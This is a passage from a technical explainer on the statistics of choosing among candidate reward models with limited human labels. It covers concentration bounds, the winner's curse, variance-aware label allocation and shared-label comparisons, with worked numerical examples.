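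The slightly larger denominator is safe if each candidate has at least $K$ labels, because the sum above is really $(2-1/K)\varepsilon$. For four candidates and 4,000 labels, both versions give 0.074.

Bubeck and colleagues also give a limit in the other direction. For any method of spending $n$ labels on $K$ candidates, including methods that react to early results, some set of candidates makes the average simple regret at least

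$$\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}},$$

which is 0.0016 in the example. This assumes that each label scores only one candidate. Apart from the constants, the two formulas differ only by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$. A cleverer division of the labels therefore cannot improve much on how the worst case shrinks with $n$. Halving it takes about four times as many labels.

The gap-dependent bound for A to D was about 0.004, far below 0.074, because it applies only to those four true means, while the 0.074 bound covers any four candidates, including the worst case. The lower limit of 0.0016 also concerns the worst case, so the average loss for A to D can be smaller, at about 0.0003 by the normal approximation.

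The true worst case for an equal split is probably much closer to the lower figure. If the agreement rates are near 0.70 and all three rivals trail the best by the same amount, the normal approximation gives an average loss of at most about 0.007, which occurs when they trail by about 0.018. For a small $K$, 0.074 is easy to improve on even without an approximation. Each rival's term $\Delta_i e^{-m\Delta_i^2}$ is at most 0.0136 when $m = 1{,}000$, whatever its gap, so three rivals contribute at most 0.041. Bubeck and colleagues avoid adding these separate maximums because the total grows in proportion to the number of rivals. With the same number of labels per candidate, their bound is smaller when there are eight or more candidates.

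### What the labels can certify

A developer can calculate all of these guarantees before collecting a label. Afterwards, the sample means make it possible to say more. The usual tool is a set of simultaneous confidence intervals, which are ranges that all contain their true means at once with a stated probability. The two-sided Hoeffding inequality and the union bound give each interval a half-width of

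$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For $K=4$, $m=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.050. With 95% confidence, every sample mean is within 0.050 of its true mean. In that case, the best candidate's true mean is at most 0.050 above its sample mean, its sample mean is no higher than the winner's, and the winner's sample mean is at most 0.050 above its own true mean. The winner's true mean is therefore within about 0.10 of the best candidate's.

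This is weaker than the 0.064 available in advance, because the intervals allow for error in each sample mean separately rather than error in the difference between two. The developer can also improve on 0.064 by using the winner's observed lead. With probability at least 0.95, no comparison between the best candidate and a rival is off by more than 0.064 in the rival's favor. If the wrong candidate wins, the best one's sample mean is no higher than the runner-up's, so the winner's true shortfall is at most 0.064 minus its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.064 or more, the developer can certify the winner as the best. In the unlucky draw where B beat A by 724 matches to 718, the lead was only 0.006, so the developer could say that B was within 0.058 of the best, and its true shortfall was 0.05.

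The intervals are still useful because they cover the agreement rates themselves. In the unlucky draw, B's interval runs from 0.674 to 0.774 and includes B's true mean of 0.70. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) emphasises that simultaneous intervals remain valid for a candidate chosen after seeing the data, because they all hold at once.

### Why the winner's sample mean is too high

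On average, the winner's sample mean exceeds its true mean, because a candidate is more likely to win when luck has raised its score. Zrnic and Fithian call this the winner's curse and note that it is worst with many close competitors. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with the related term "optimizer's curse".

Suppose every candidate has a true agreement rate of 0.70 and is tested on its own 1,000 labels. Each measured rate then has a standard deviation of 0.0145. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it. The winner's measured rate therefore exceeds its true rate by an average of about 0.015 with four candidates and 0.027 with twenty. With twenty candidates, a developer would typically report an agreement rate of nearly 73% for a model whose true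 rate is 70%.

There would be no selection error in this case, since every candidate is as good as the best. Among A to D, by contrast, A almost always wins on merit, and the winner's average excess is only about 0.0003. Picking a candidate and estimating its value are therefore separate problems, and *Valuing Winners* argues that they need different corrections. A guarantee on simple regret is enough for a developer who only has to choose, but not for one who must decide whether the winner is good enough to use.

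### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to report the winner's simultaneous interval instead of its sample mean alone. This requires no extra labels, and the interval is not much wider than one for a single candidate named in advance. With 1,000 labels, the half-width is 0.043 for one such candidate, 0.050 when choosing among four, and 0.058 when choosing among twenty.

Zrnic and Fithian narrow the error bound further with a method they call the zoom correction. It tests each possible set of true means against the data, allowing each sample mean a margin of error. The margin is a common radius or half the candidate's gap, whichever is larger. A candidate far behind gets such a wide margin that it uses almost none of the permitted 5% chance of error, which leaves more for the contenders. If only two of the twenty candidates were contenders, the half-width would fall from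 0.058 to about 0.047.

Other methods build intervals from the distribution of the winner's score given that it won. Zrnic and Fithian report that these intervals are often very wide when several candidates are close, and that one standard version has infinite expected length. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the selection. They report that this gives shorter intervals than existing approaches while choosing almost as well.

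A developer can also hold back some labels and use them only on the winner. The winner's average on these fresh labels is unbiased, and an ordinary Hoeffding interval applies to it. With four candidates this is hardly worthwhile. Holding back 800 of the 4,000 labels would narrow the winner's interval only from 0.050 to 0.048 on each side, while the tolerance guaranteed for the choice would grow from 0.064 to 0.072. It is much more useful with 64 candidates, where an equal split of all the labels gives each candidate 62 labels and a simultaneous interval of about 0.25 on each side. Holding back 800 reduces the number per candidate to 50 but narrows the winner's interval to 0.048.

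A more elaborate method, SIREN, reuses the same data for both purposes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for adaptive benchmarking, in which developers search for a better prompt or configuration by repeatedly scoring versions on benchmark questions. Once the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed, SIREN splits a separate pool of questions in two. It uses one part to assign each version a weight and the other to score the weighted mixture, and averages the results over ten such splits. It estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions.

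Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven language models and two search methods. The winner's own score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. But the comparison favours SIREN because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule. The researchers acknowledge that the other methods' differences from the reference reflect both estimation error and a difference in what the methods estimate.

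That difference can be large. SIREN's main experiments use weights proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is a version's score between 0 and 1, so versions with similar scores get similar weights. With the true means of A to D, A gets a weight of only 27% and the mixture score is 0.678, while a developer who intends to use A would want an estimate of A's own mean, 0.75. Putting more weight on the top scorer would bring the mixture score closer to that mean, but SIREN's guarantee holds only for large samples and relies on smooth weights. In a simulation with near-ties, intervals meant to cover the target 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method chose just the top scorer. A developer choosing a single reward model can estimate its mean more directly with fresh labels.

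### Certifying the winner on held-out data

Choosing the highest sample mean always produces a winner, even if every candidate is poor. A developer can use a test on held-out data to reject a poor winner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test to a policy. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It splits the data in two, trains a candidate policy on the first part, and calculates the policy's average cost on the second. HC-RLHF returns the policy only if an upper confidence limit on this average is below a threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

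The policy is fixed before the test begins, so the held-out costs are independent and unbiased. The method can return an unsafe policy only if the confidence limit falls below the true average cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Chittepu and colleagues calculate the limit with Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. They note that Hoeffding's inequality would work without this assumption if the costs are bounded.

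In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned an unsafe policy. This is consistent with the guarantee but barely enough evidence to support it independently, since a method with a true failure rate of 9.5% would still have no failures in 30 trials about 5% of the time. The certificate covers only the score of a learned cost model, not people's own judgements of harm, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the ones in the test.

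A developer choosing a reward model can avoid the first limitation by testing the winner on human labels directly. Suppose the developer requires a true agreement rate of at least 0.70 and sets aside 800 labels for the test. The one-sided 95% Hoeffding limit is 0.043 below the sample mean, so the winner must match people on at least 595 of the 800. A, with a true mean of 0.75, would pass about two times in three. Because a reward model can fail the test and still meet the standard, the developer may reasonably collect more labels after a failure. These should be new, because trying one candidate after another on the same 800 until one passes would bring back the selection bias that the test was meant to remove.

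## How does the variance of each candidate's scores change the bound?

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it gives the same bound however much the scores vary within that range. Bounds that also use the variance can be tighter. The improvement is modest for yes-or-no agreement scores. With 1,000 labels per candidate, the bound on the chance that B beats A falls from 0.082 to 0.049. With graded scores that vary little, a developer may need only a quarter as many labels. The developer can also use the variances to divide the labels unequally among the candidates, but a rule based on variance alone can give most of the labels to the wrong ones.

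### The largest variance a score can have

The variance of a score $X$, $\sigma^2 = E[(X-\mu)^2]$, is its average squared distance from its true mean $\mu$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the square root of the variance. Here the variance measures how much a candidate's agreement scores vary from one label to the next, not how much the reward model's own outputs vary.

If $X$ lies between 0 and 1, then $X^2 \le X$, so

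$$\sigma^2 = E[X^2] - \mu^2 \le \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu) \le \tfrac14.$$

The limit of 1/4 is Popoviciu's inequality for this range, and the same 1/4 appears in the proof of Hoeffding's lemma. The first inequality becomes an equality when every score is 0 or 1, so yes-or-no scores have the largest variance that their mean permits. An agreement rate of 0.70 gives a variance of 0.21, which is 84% of the maximum of 1/4. For the trained reward models that Frick and colleagues tested, the variances are between 88% and 98% of that maximum. Only very high or very low agreement rates reduce the variance much, such as a rate of 0.95, which gives 0.0475.

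Graded scores can vary far less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, measured the spread on several tasks by scoring a starting prompt on 16 test items. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the standard deviation averaged 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. On a task that stacks several instructions in one request, it averaged 0.23, or a variance of about 0.05. Yes-or-no scores with that task's mean of about 0.71 would have a standard deviation of 0.45, so many of the scores must have been partial credit.

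### Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality, named after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, uses both the variance and the range. Let $S$ be a sum of independent terms, let $V$ be the sum of their variances, and let $b$ be the most by which any term can exceed its own expected value. Then

$$P(S - E[S] \ge t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2V + \tfrac23 bt}\right).$$

The term $2V$ is what a bell curve with the same variance would give. The term $\tfrac23 bt$ allows for rare, large scores, which can occur even when the variance is small. Suppose a candidate scores 1 on one label in a thousand and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.001. With 100 labels, the formula without the second term would put the chance of two or more scores of 1 at about 1 in 70 million. The true chance is about 1 in 216. Bernstein's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.085, or about 1 in 12, which is loose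 but valid.

The proof follows Hoeffding's up to the point where each factor needs a limit of its own. Let $Y$ be one term minus its expected value. For a positive $\lambda$, we can write

$$e^{\lambda Y} = 1 + \lambda Y + Y^2 g(Y), \qquad g(y) = \frac{e^{\lambda y} - 1 - \lambda y}{y^2}.$$

The function $g$ increases with $y$, so replacing $g(Y)$ with $g(b)$ can only raise the right-hand side. Since $Y$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, $E[e^{\lambda Y}] \le 1 + \sigma^2 g(b) \le e^{\sigma^2 g(b)}$. Multiplying the factors and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives Bennett's inequality, which George Bennett published in 1962. Bernstein's inequality is slightly weaker but easier to calculate.

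To compare candidate $i$ with the best, we again treat the difference in sample means as a sum of $2m$ terms, each a score divided by $m$. Now $V = (\sigma_i^2+\sigma_*^2)/m$ and $b = 1/m$, so

$$P(\hat\mu_i \ge \hat\mu_*) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{m\Delta_i^2}{2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_*^2) + \tfrac23\Delta_i}\right).$$

Hoeffding's bound, $e^{-m\Delta_i^2}$, has 1 in place of this denominator, so Bernstein's bound is tighter when $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_*^2$ is below $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13\Delta_i$. For yes-or-no scores and a gap of 0.05, this happens when the two agreement rates average more than about 0.59 or less than about 0.41.

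A and B have variances of 0.1875 and 0.21. The denominator is $0.795 + 0.033 = 0.828$, and the bound is $e^{-2.5/0.828} = 0.049$. Bennett's inequality gives the same figure to three decimal places. The bound is 0.055 in a cruder calculation that first subtracts the scores in pairs and allows each difference to deviate from its mean by as much as 2.

If every score is strictly 0 or 1, the developer can do slightly better by calculating the expected exponential exactly. The best choice of $\lambda$ then gives

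$$P(\hat\mu_i \ge \hat\mu_*) \le \left[1 - \left(\sqrt{\mu_*(1-\mu_i)} - \sqrt{\mu_i(1-\mu_*)}\right)^2\right]^m,$$

which is 0.043 for A and B. All of these bounds are still far above the normal approximation of 0.006.

For candidates A to D, the sum of the Bernstein terms for the three rivals falls to 0.05 with 993 labels per candidate, about 17% fewer than the 1,199 required with Hoeffding's inequality. The saving is much larger when the scores vary less. For two candidates with a gap of 0.05, 294 labels each are enough when the standard deviation is 0.23, as on the stacked-instruction task. When it is 0.48, as on SuperGPQA, the number rises to 1,145.

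Compressing the scale does not change the bound, because dividing every score by four also divides the standard deviation, the gap between candidates and $b$ by four. Graded labels help only if they reduce the standard deviation by a larger factor than they reduce the gap.

### Estimating the variance from the labels

The developer rarely knows the variances in advance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a bound that uses the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ instead. For a candidate with $m$ independent scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

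$$\mu - \hat\mu \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}.$$

If the variance is known, Bennett's inequality gives a similar bound, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(2/\delta)$ and a second term of only $\ln(1/\delta)/(3m)$. Both differences come from having to estimate the variance when it is unknown. Maurer and Pontil show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(m-1)}$. They then use the union bound to combine this result with Bennett's inequality, allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/2$.

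The table shows how far a sample mean could fall below the true mean, with 95% confidence and 1,000 labels. It assumes that the sample variance equals the true variance.

| Scores | Variance | Hoeffding | Bennett, variance known | Maurer and Pontil, variance estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, agreement rate 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Graded, standard deviation 0.23 | 0.0529 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
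| Graded, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.017 |

For A, the estimated-variance bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only with about 32,500 labels or more. For B, whose variance is 0.21, it is never tighter at this confidence level, because the larger logarithm outweighs the smaller variance. For scores with a standard deviation of 0.23, it is tighter from about 210 labels, and for scores with a standard deviation of 0.10, from about 84. Hoeffding's inequality or the exact formula for yes-or-no scores is therefore a better choice for ordinary agreement scores. Choosing whichever bound looks tighter after seeing the labels would require splitting the permitted error between them.

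A small pilot sample can help with planning even if it can't support a guarantee. Liu and colleagues use their 16 scores to decide how many test items each later comparison needs, setting the number to $(\hat\sigma/0.10)^2$ but keeping it between 10 and 30. But with 16 scores and $\delta=0.05$, Maurer and Pontil's bound allows the true standard deviation to exceed the sample standard deviation by up to 0.63. The standard deviation of such scores cannot exceed 0.5, so the bound excludes no possible value.

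Maurer and Pontil also suggest using the variance to choose a candidate. In terms of scores, their rule picks the candidate with the highest value of $\hat\mu - \lambda\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/m}$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if some optimal option has zero variance, the rule's expected shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, and they construct a case where the shortfall from choosing by the mean alone shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt m$. The rule makes little difference for yes-or-no scores. Above one half, a higher agreement rate means a lower variance, so with equal numbers of labels the candidate with the highest mean also has the smallest penalty, and both rules pick it.

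### Splitting the labels between two candidates

Suppose two candidates have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the developer can give them $n_1$ and $n_2$ labels out of a total of $n$. The variance of the difference in their sample means is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2}.$$

One more label for candidate $i$ reduces the variance of the difference by about $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. At the best split, this reduction is the same for either candidate, so $\sigma_1/n_1 = \sigma_2/n_2$, and each candidate gets labels in proportion to its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who used it for survey sampling in 1934. It lowers the variance of the difference from $2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/n$ with an equal split to $(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2/n$.

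With standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, Neyman allocation gives the first candidate 20% of the labels and the second 80%. An equal split needs 1.36 times as many labels for the same precision, so Neyman allocation reduces the number of labels by about 26%. If the scores are normally distributed and the gap is 0.05, about 600 labels in total guarantee an error probability of at most 0.05, compared with about 815 under an equal split.

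No method can do much better for two such candidates. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, study two arms whose scores are normally distributed with known variances. They prove that, as the target error probability $\delta$ becomes small, the best possible number of labels approaches

$$\frac{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

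with either a fixed budget or fixed confidence. The factor lost by splitting equally, $2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)^2$, is never more than 2. They also find that equal splitting is nearly optimal in most cases when scores are yes or no.

For example, A and B have standard deviations of 0.433 and 0.458, so Neyman allocation would divide 2,000 labels into 972 for A and 1,028 for B. This saves less than 0.1% of the labels compared with an equal split. The standard deviations of two yes-or-no candidates can differ greatly only if their agreement rates also differ greatly, and then the choice is easy anyway.

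### Splitting the labels among many candidates

With more than two candidates, the best way to divide the labels depends on the gaps between the candidates' mean scores as well as on the variances. A candidate needs more labels if its scores are noisier or its mean is closer to the best candidate's. The best candidate needs a large share because it is part of every comparison.

Researchers who choose between designs by computer simulation use a rule called optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues published in 2000. It gives each rival labels in proportion to $\sigma_i^2/\Delta_i^2$, and sets the best candidate's number to

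$$n_* = \sigma_*\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne *}\frac{n_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

With only one rival, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) reduces to Neyman allocation. OCBA is an approximation that assumes the best candidate has many more labels than any single rival.

In 2004, Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja approached the problem through large-deviation theory, which studies how quickly the probabilities of rare events shrink. As the budget grows, each rival's chance of beating the best falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the split. The rival with the slowest rate eventually accounts for nearly all the error, so the best split makes the slowest rate as fast as possible. At that split all the rates are equal, because otherwise the developer could move labels from a rival with a fast rate to one with a slow rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means that

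$$\frac{\Delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2/n_i + \sigma_*^2/n_*}$$

is the same for every rival, with the same formula for $n_*$ as before. Their theory also covers other distributions, with a different expression for the rate.

The table applies these rules, and a split in proportion to variance, to 4,000 labels for A to D. The error probabilities use the normal approximation.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Approximate error probability |
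|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| In proportion to variance | 867 | 971 | 1,052 | 1,110 | 0.008 |
| OCBA | 1,651 | 1,680 | 455 | 214 | 0.0006 |
| Large deviations | 1,752 | 1,830 | 291 | 127 | 0.0012 |

OCBA reduces the error about tenfold. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the gaps, since the four variances are similar. The large-deviation split does worse than OCBA here because it makes three rivals equally likely to be chosen, and with 4,000 labels their chances add up to a larger error. Its error falls below OCBA's only at about 11,000 labels, when both error probabilities are already below one in ten million.

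Splitting the labels in proportion to variance is worse than splitting them equally. It gives most labels to D, the weakest candidate, because D's agreement rate is closest to one half. Even with two candidates, it is no better than an equal split. It makes $\sigma_1^2/n_1$ and $\sigma_2^2/n_2$ equal, but their sum is $2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/n$ under both splits.

To use OCBA or the large-deviation split, the developer would have to know the gaps, and so already know which candidate is best. In practice the developer can start with a few labels for each candidate, estimate the means and variances, and adjust the split as more labels arrive. But if a good candidate's first scores happen to be low, its estimated gap will be large and it will get few further labels to correct the estimate. Because the split now depends on the scores, any guarantee needs its own proof.

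### What is proved when the variances are unknown

*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) provides such a proof for a method that discards half the candidates after each round. Within a round, each label goes to the candidate whose sample mean has the largest variance, $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, so the candidates end the round with labels in proportion to the variances of their scores. The method is called SHVar when the variances are known and SHAdaVar when they are estimated.

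SHAdaVar deliberately overestimates each variance. If a candidate's first few scores happened to be alike, a plain estimate would treat it as almost free of noise and starve it of labels. With $N$ labels, the method multiplies the sample variance by

$$\frac{1}{1 - 2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(N-1)}}.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, this roughly doubles the estimate after 51 labels and raises it by 12% after 1,001. The formula works only when $N$ exceeds $4\ln(1/\delta)+1$, so each candidate first gets about 13 labels in every round.

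For SHVar, Lalitha and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le 2\log_2 K\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{4\log_2 K\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. The proof assumes normally distributed scores. Applied to A to D, the formula gives 0.94, far above the 0.082 from Hoeffding's inequality and an equal split. The bound for SHAdaVar replaces the sum of the variances with $K$ times the largest one, so it does not show any benefit from having some candidates with low variance.

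The evidence that the method helps is experimental. Lalitha and colleagues simulated 64 candidates with normally distributed scores, giving every second candidate a low variance. SHVar made the fewest errors at every budget, and SHAdaVar approached it as the budget grew. In a second test, they chose among films using a million ratings from the MovieLens website, after filling in missing ratings with a statistical model. Both methods did best at most budgets, although the ratings were not normally distributed. However, they had picked films whose means and variances resembled the first simulation, including some high-variance films among the strongest contenders. The rule should help in that situation, but it wastes labels when the noisy candidates are the weak ones, as with C and D.

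Balagopalan and colleagues prove a bound that depends on each candidate's own gap and variance. Their method runs a fixed-confidence procedure several times, each with a share of the budget. If the variances are known, the number of labels it needs is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the sum of $\sigma_i^2/\Delta_i^2$ over all the candidates, where the best candidate's gap is its lead over the nearest rival. The corresponding sum for SHVar uses the smallest gap in every term. For A to D, the sum is 192 for their method and 346 for SHVar. If the variances are unknown and the scores have a fixed range, each candidate adds a further $1/\Delta_i$, much like the range term in Bernstein's inequality. In a simulation with one close rival and 30 distant ones, their method made fewer errors than SHVar at every budget except the smallest, 1,000. The researchers say the method is less practical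 for small problems because the repeated runs do not share samples.

### Estimating every score well is a different goal

A similar rule works well for estimating many scores at once. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) considers a language model that grades answers and may grade the same answer differently each time. Each answer is an arm with an unknown average grade, and the aim is to minimize the largest error among the estimated averages. The paper's first method, ROBIN, sends each query to the answer with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$, the variance of its grades divided by the number of times it has been queried. The second, ROBIN-HOOD, is for unknown variances. It first queries every answer equally often, then follows the same rule with variance estimates that err on the high side.

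For a budget of $B$ queries and $K$ answers, their proof for ROBIN bounds the largest error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{B}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Splitting in proportion to variance is right for this goal because it makes every estimate equally precise. ROBIN-HOOD has a bound of the same form, with a larger constant and logarithm, if the noise is normally distributed.

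Saha and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small language models each graded every answer 30 times on helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity, and the simulated queries drew from these stored grades. Across the eight combinations of model and attribute, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error after 50,000 queries was 16% to 36% lower than that of splitting the queries equally. For helpfulness graded by GPT-4.1 nano, the largest error was 0.265 with ROBIN-HOOD and 0.413 with an equal split.

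The researchers conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many queries as an equal split. Their results support this only roughly, since ROBIN-HOOD with 50,000 queries beat an equal split of 100,000 in four of the eight combinations and fell short in the other four. Performance also depended on the length of the first phase, in which queries are split equally, and the researchers tuned this length on the same experiments. The method did well with a first phase of about 20,000 queries, but with one of about 11,000 its advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 queries.

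These results do not carry over to choosing a reward model, because the bound covers the error in each estimate and a selection error depends on the differences between the best candidate and its rivals. For A to D, the rule would produce the split that favours D. The rule would suit a developer who had to publish an equally precise agreement rate for every candidate.

The choice of judge also matters. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the problem to several judges with different costs, each with its own unknown variance on each answer. If the judges are unbiased, spending a fixed sum on one whose labels cost $c$ each and have variance $\sigma^2$ gives an estimate with variance proportional to $c\sigma^2$. An expert who costs four times as much as a crowd worker is then worth hiring only if the expert's scores have less than a quarter of the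 variance. For example, if scores record yes-or-no agreement and the agreement rate with crowd workers is 0.70, the rate with experts would have to exceed 0.94, unless expert labels also widened the gap between candidates.

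## Can one human label score every candidate?

A finished reward model can rank any pair of answers without human help, so one human judgement of the pair is enough to score every candidate on it. Splitting the labels among the candidates therefore wastes most of the budget. With 64 candidates, a smallest gap of 0.05 and a permitted error probability of 0.05, an equal split requires 182,784 labels in total, while sharing them requires 5,712. Comparing two candidates that usually rank pairs alike takes far fewer, because the developer can find the pairs on which they differ before paying anyone to judge them.

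Sharing works only if the candidates are already trained and none of them needs labels of its own.

### The bound for shared labels

Suppose the developer scores all $K$ candidates on the same $n$ labelled pairs. On each pair, the difference between a worse candidate $i$'s agreement score and the best candidate's is 1 if only candidate $i$ matches the person, −1 if only the best candidate does, and 0 otherwise. The expected difference is $-\Delta_i$, and candidate $i$ can win only if the average difference over the $n$ pairs is at least 0.

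The two scores on one pair are not independent, since both reward models face the same answers and the same judge. But the pairs are independent of one another, so the $n$ differences are too, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to them directly. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. After division by $n$, the squared widths add up to $n \times 4/n^2 = 4/n$, and the general form of the inequality gives

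$$P(\hat\mu_i \ge \hat\mu_*) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\Delta_i^2}{4/n}\right) = e^{-n\Delta_i^2/2}.$$

The union bound needs no independence, so the developer can still add up the worse candidates:

$$P(\text{selection error}) \le \sum_{i\ne *} e^{-n\Delta_i^2/2} \le (K-1)\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

For A to D with 4,000 shared labels, the sum is 0.007, compared with 0.082 for an equal split. To bring the simpler form down to $\delta$, the developer needs

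$$n \ge \frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}.$$

The total for an equal split has $K$ in place of the 2. The table compares the two totals for a smallest gap of 0.05 and an error probability of 0.05.

| Candidates ($K$) | Total labels, equal split | Total labels, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,398 | 2,397 |
| 4 | 6,552 | 3,276 |
| 16 | 36,512 | 4,564 |
| 64 | 182,784 | 5,712 |

With shared labels, going from 4 candidates to 64 requires only 2,436 more labels, so a developer who can easily produce extra candidates has much less reason to leave any out of the test.

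Sharing labels also tightens the error bound on the winner. With 4,000 shared labels and four candidates, its agreement rate is within 0.045 of the best with probability at least 0.95, compared with 0.064 for an equal split. The simultaneous intervals for the four agreement rates shrink from 0.050 to 0.025 on each side. The lower bound on average simple regret from Bubeck and colleagues no longer applies, because it assumes that each label scores only one candidate.

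Hoeffding's inequality shows almost no gain from sharing labels between two candidates because it covers the worst case, in which the two reward models disagree on every pair and every difference is 1 or −1. Candidates for the same job usually agree much more often, so the bound usually understates the gain.

### How often the candidates disagree

Suppose A and B both match people on 65% of pairs, A alone matches on 10%, B alone on 5%, and neither on the remaining 20%. Their agreement rates are then 0.75 and 0.70, as before. The difference between their scores is 1 or −1 on only 15% of pairs, so its variance is

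$$v = 0.10 + 0.05 - (0.10-0.05)^2 = 0.1475.$$

If their scores were uncorrelated, the variance would be the sum of the separate variances, 0.3975.

Liu and colleagues give a bound for this situation in their paper on BudgetAPO, a program that improves the prompt for a language model by repeatedly rewriting it. The program keeps a rewritten prompt only if it scores higher than the current one on the same test items. Their proposition concerns two options that the experimenter fixes before drawing $n$ independent items. It applies Bernstein's inequality to the differences between the options' scores and gives

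$$P(\text{the better option fails to lead}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2v+\tfrac43\Delta}\right).$$

With 1,000 shared labels, this limits the chance that B ties or beats A to about 0.001, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.29. The proposition is slightly looser than necessary because it allows each difference to deviate from its mean by up to 2. In the direction that could cause an error, it can deviate by at most 1.05, and using that figure halves the bound to 0.0005. The actual chance is about 0.00002, according to the normal approximation.

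A given pair of agreement rates allows very different amounts of overlap. The table applies the proposition to four cases, including the smallest and largest possible disagreement.

| A alone matches | B alone matches | Variance of the difference | Bound with 1,000 shared labels | Labels needed for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.0475 | 0.0000002 | 194 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.1475 | 0.001 | 434 |
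| 22.5% | 17.5% | 0.3975 | 0.055 | 1,033 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.5475 | 0.116 | 1,393 |

In the third row the scores are uncorrelated, and in the fourth B tends to succeed where A fails. Liu and colleagues point out that pairing increases the variance in cases like the fourth, but they hold the number of scores per option fixed, whereas a developer who pays for human labels cares about the total number of labels. For a given total, sharing labels never gives a larger variance than splitting them equally, because sharing doubles the number of scores for each of the two candidates, and negative correlation can at most double the variance of the difference.

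Liu and colleagues note that their program cannot observe $v$ or $\Delta$. A developer comparing two reward models can bound $v$ if every score is 0 or 1, because $v$ is then at most the share of pairs on which the models disagree, and the developer can measure that share on unlabelled pairs. Using 0.15 in the formula instead of 0.1475 still gives a bound of about 0.001. The developer still doesn't know the gap $\Delta$, but can use a tolerance in its place.

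The experiments with BudgetAPO provide little evidence about the value of pairing. In one variant, the program drew new test items at each step and scored both the current prompt and its competitors on them. Its average over seven benchmarks was 1.4 percentage points lower, but the comparisons were still paired, so the loss reflects the extra scoring and the change of items. Nearly all of the loss came from one benchmark, HotpotQA, and the average drop on the other six was about 0.1 points. The comparisons also use only 10 to 30 items. With 30 items and the figures for A and B, the bound would be 0.81.

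Its guarantee also depends on fixing the options before seeing the labels. BudgetAPO generates new prompts based on failures on the test items, and Liu and colleagues say that their proposition does not cover the whole search. The guarantee also does not cover a developer who adjusts a reward model after inspecting its mistakes and then retests it on the same labels.

Researchers use a similar paired analysis to compare language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies it to every pair of models in a collection and separates two sources of noise: the sampling of questions and the randomness in a model's answers. A reward model that computes a fixed score has none of the second kind of noise, but one that writes out a verdict may give different verdicts on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces that noise without using more human labels.

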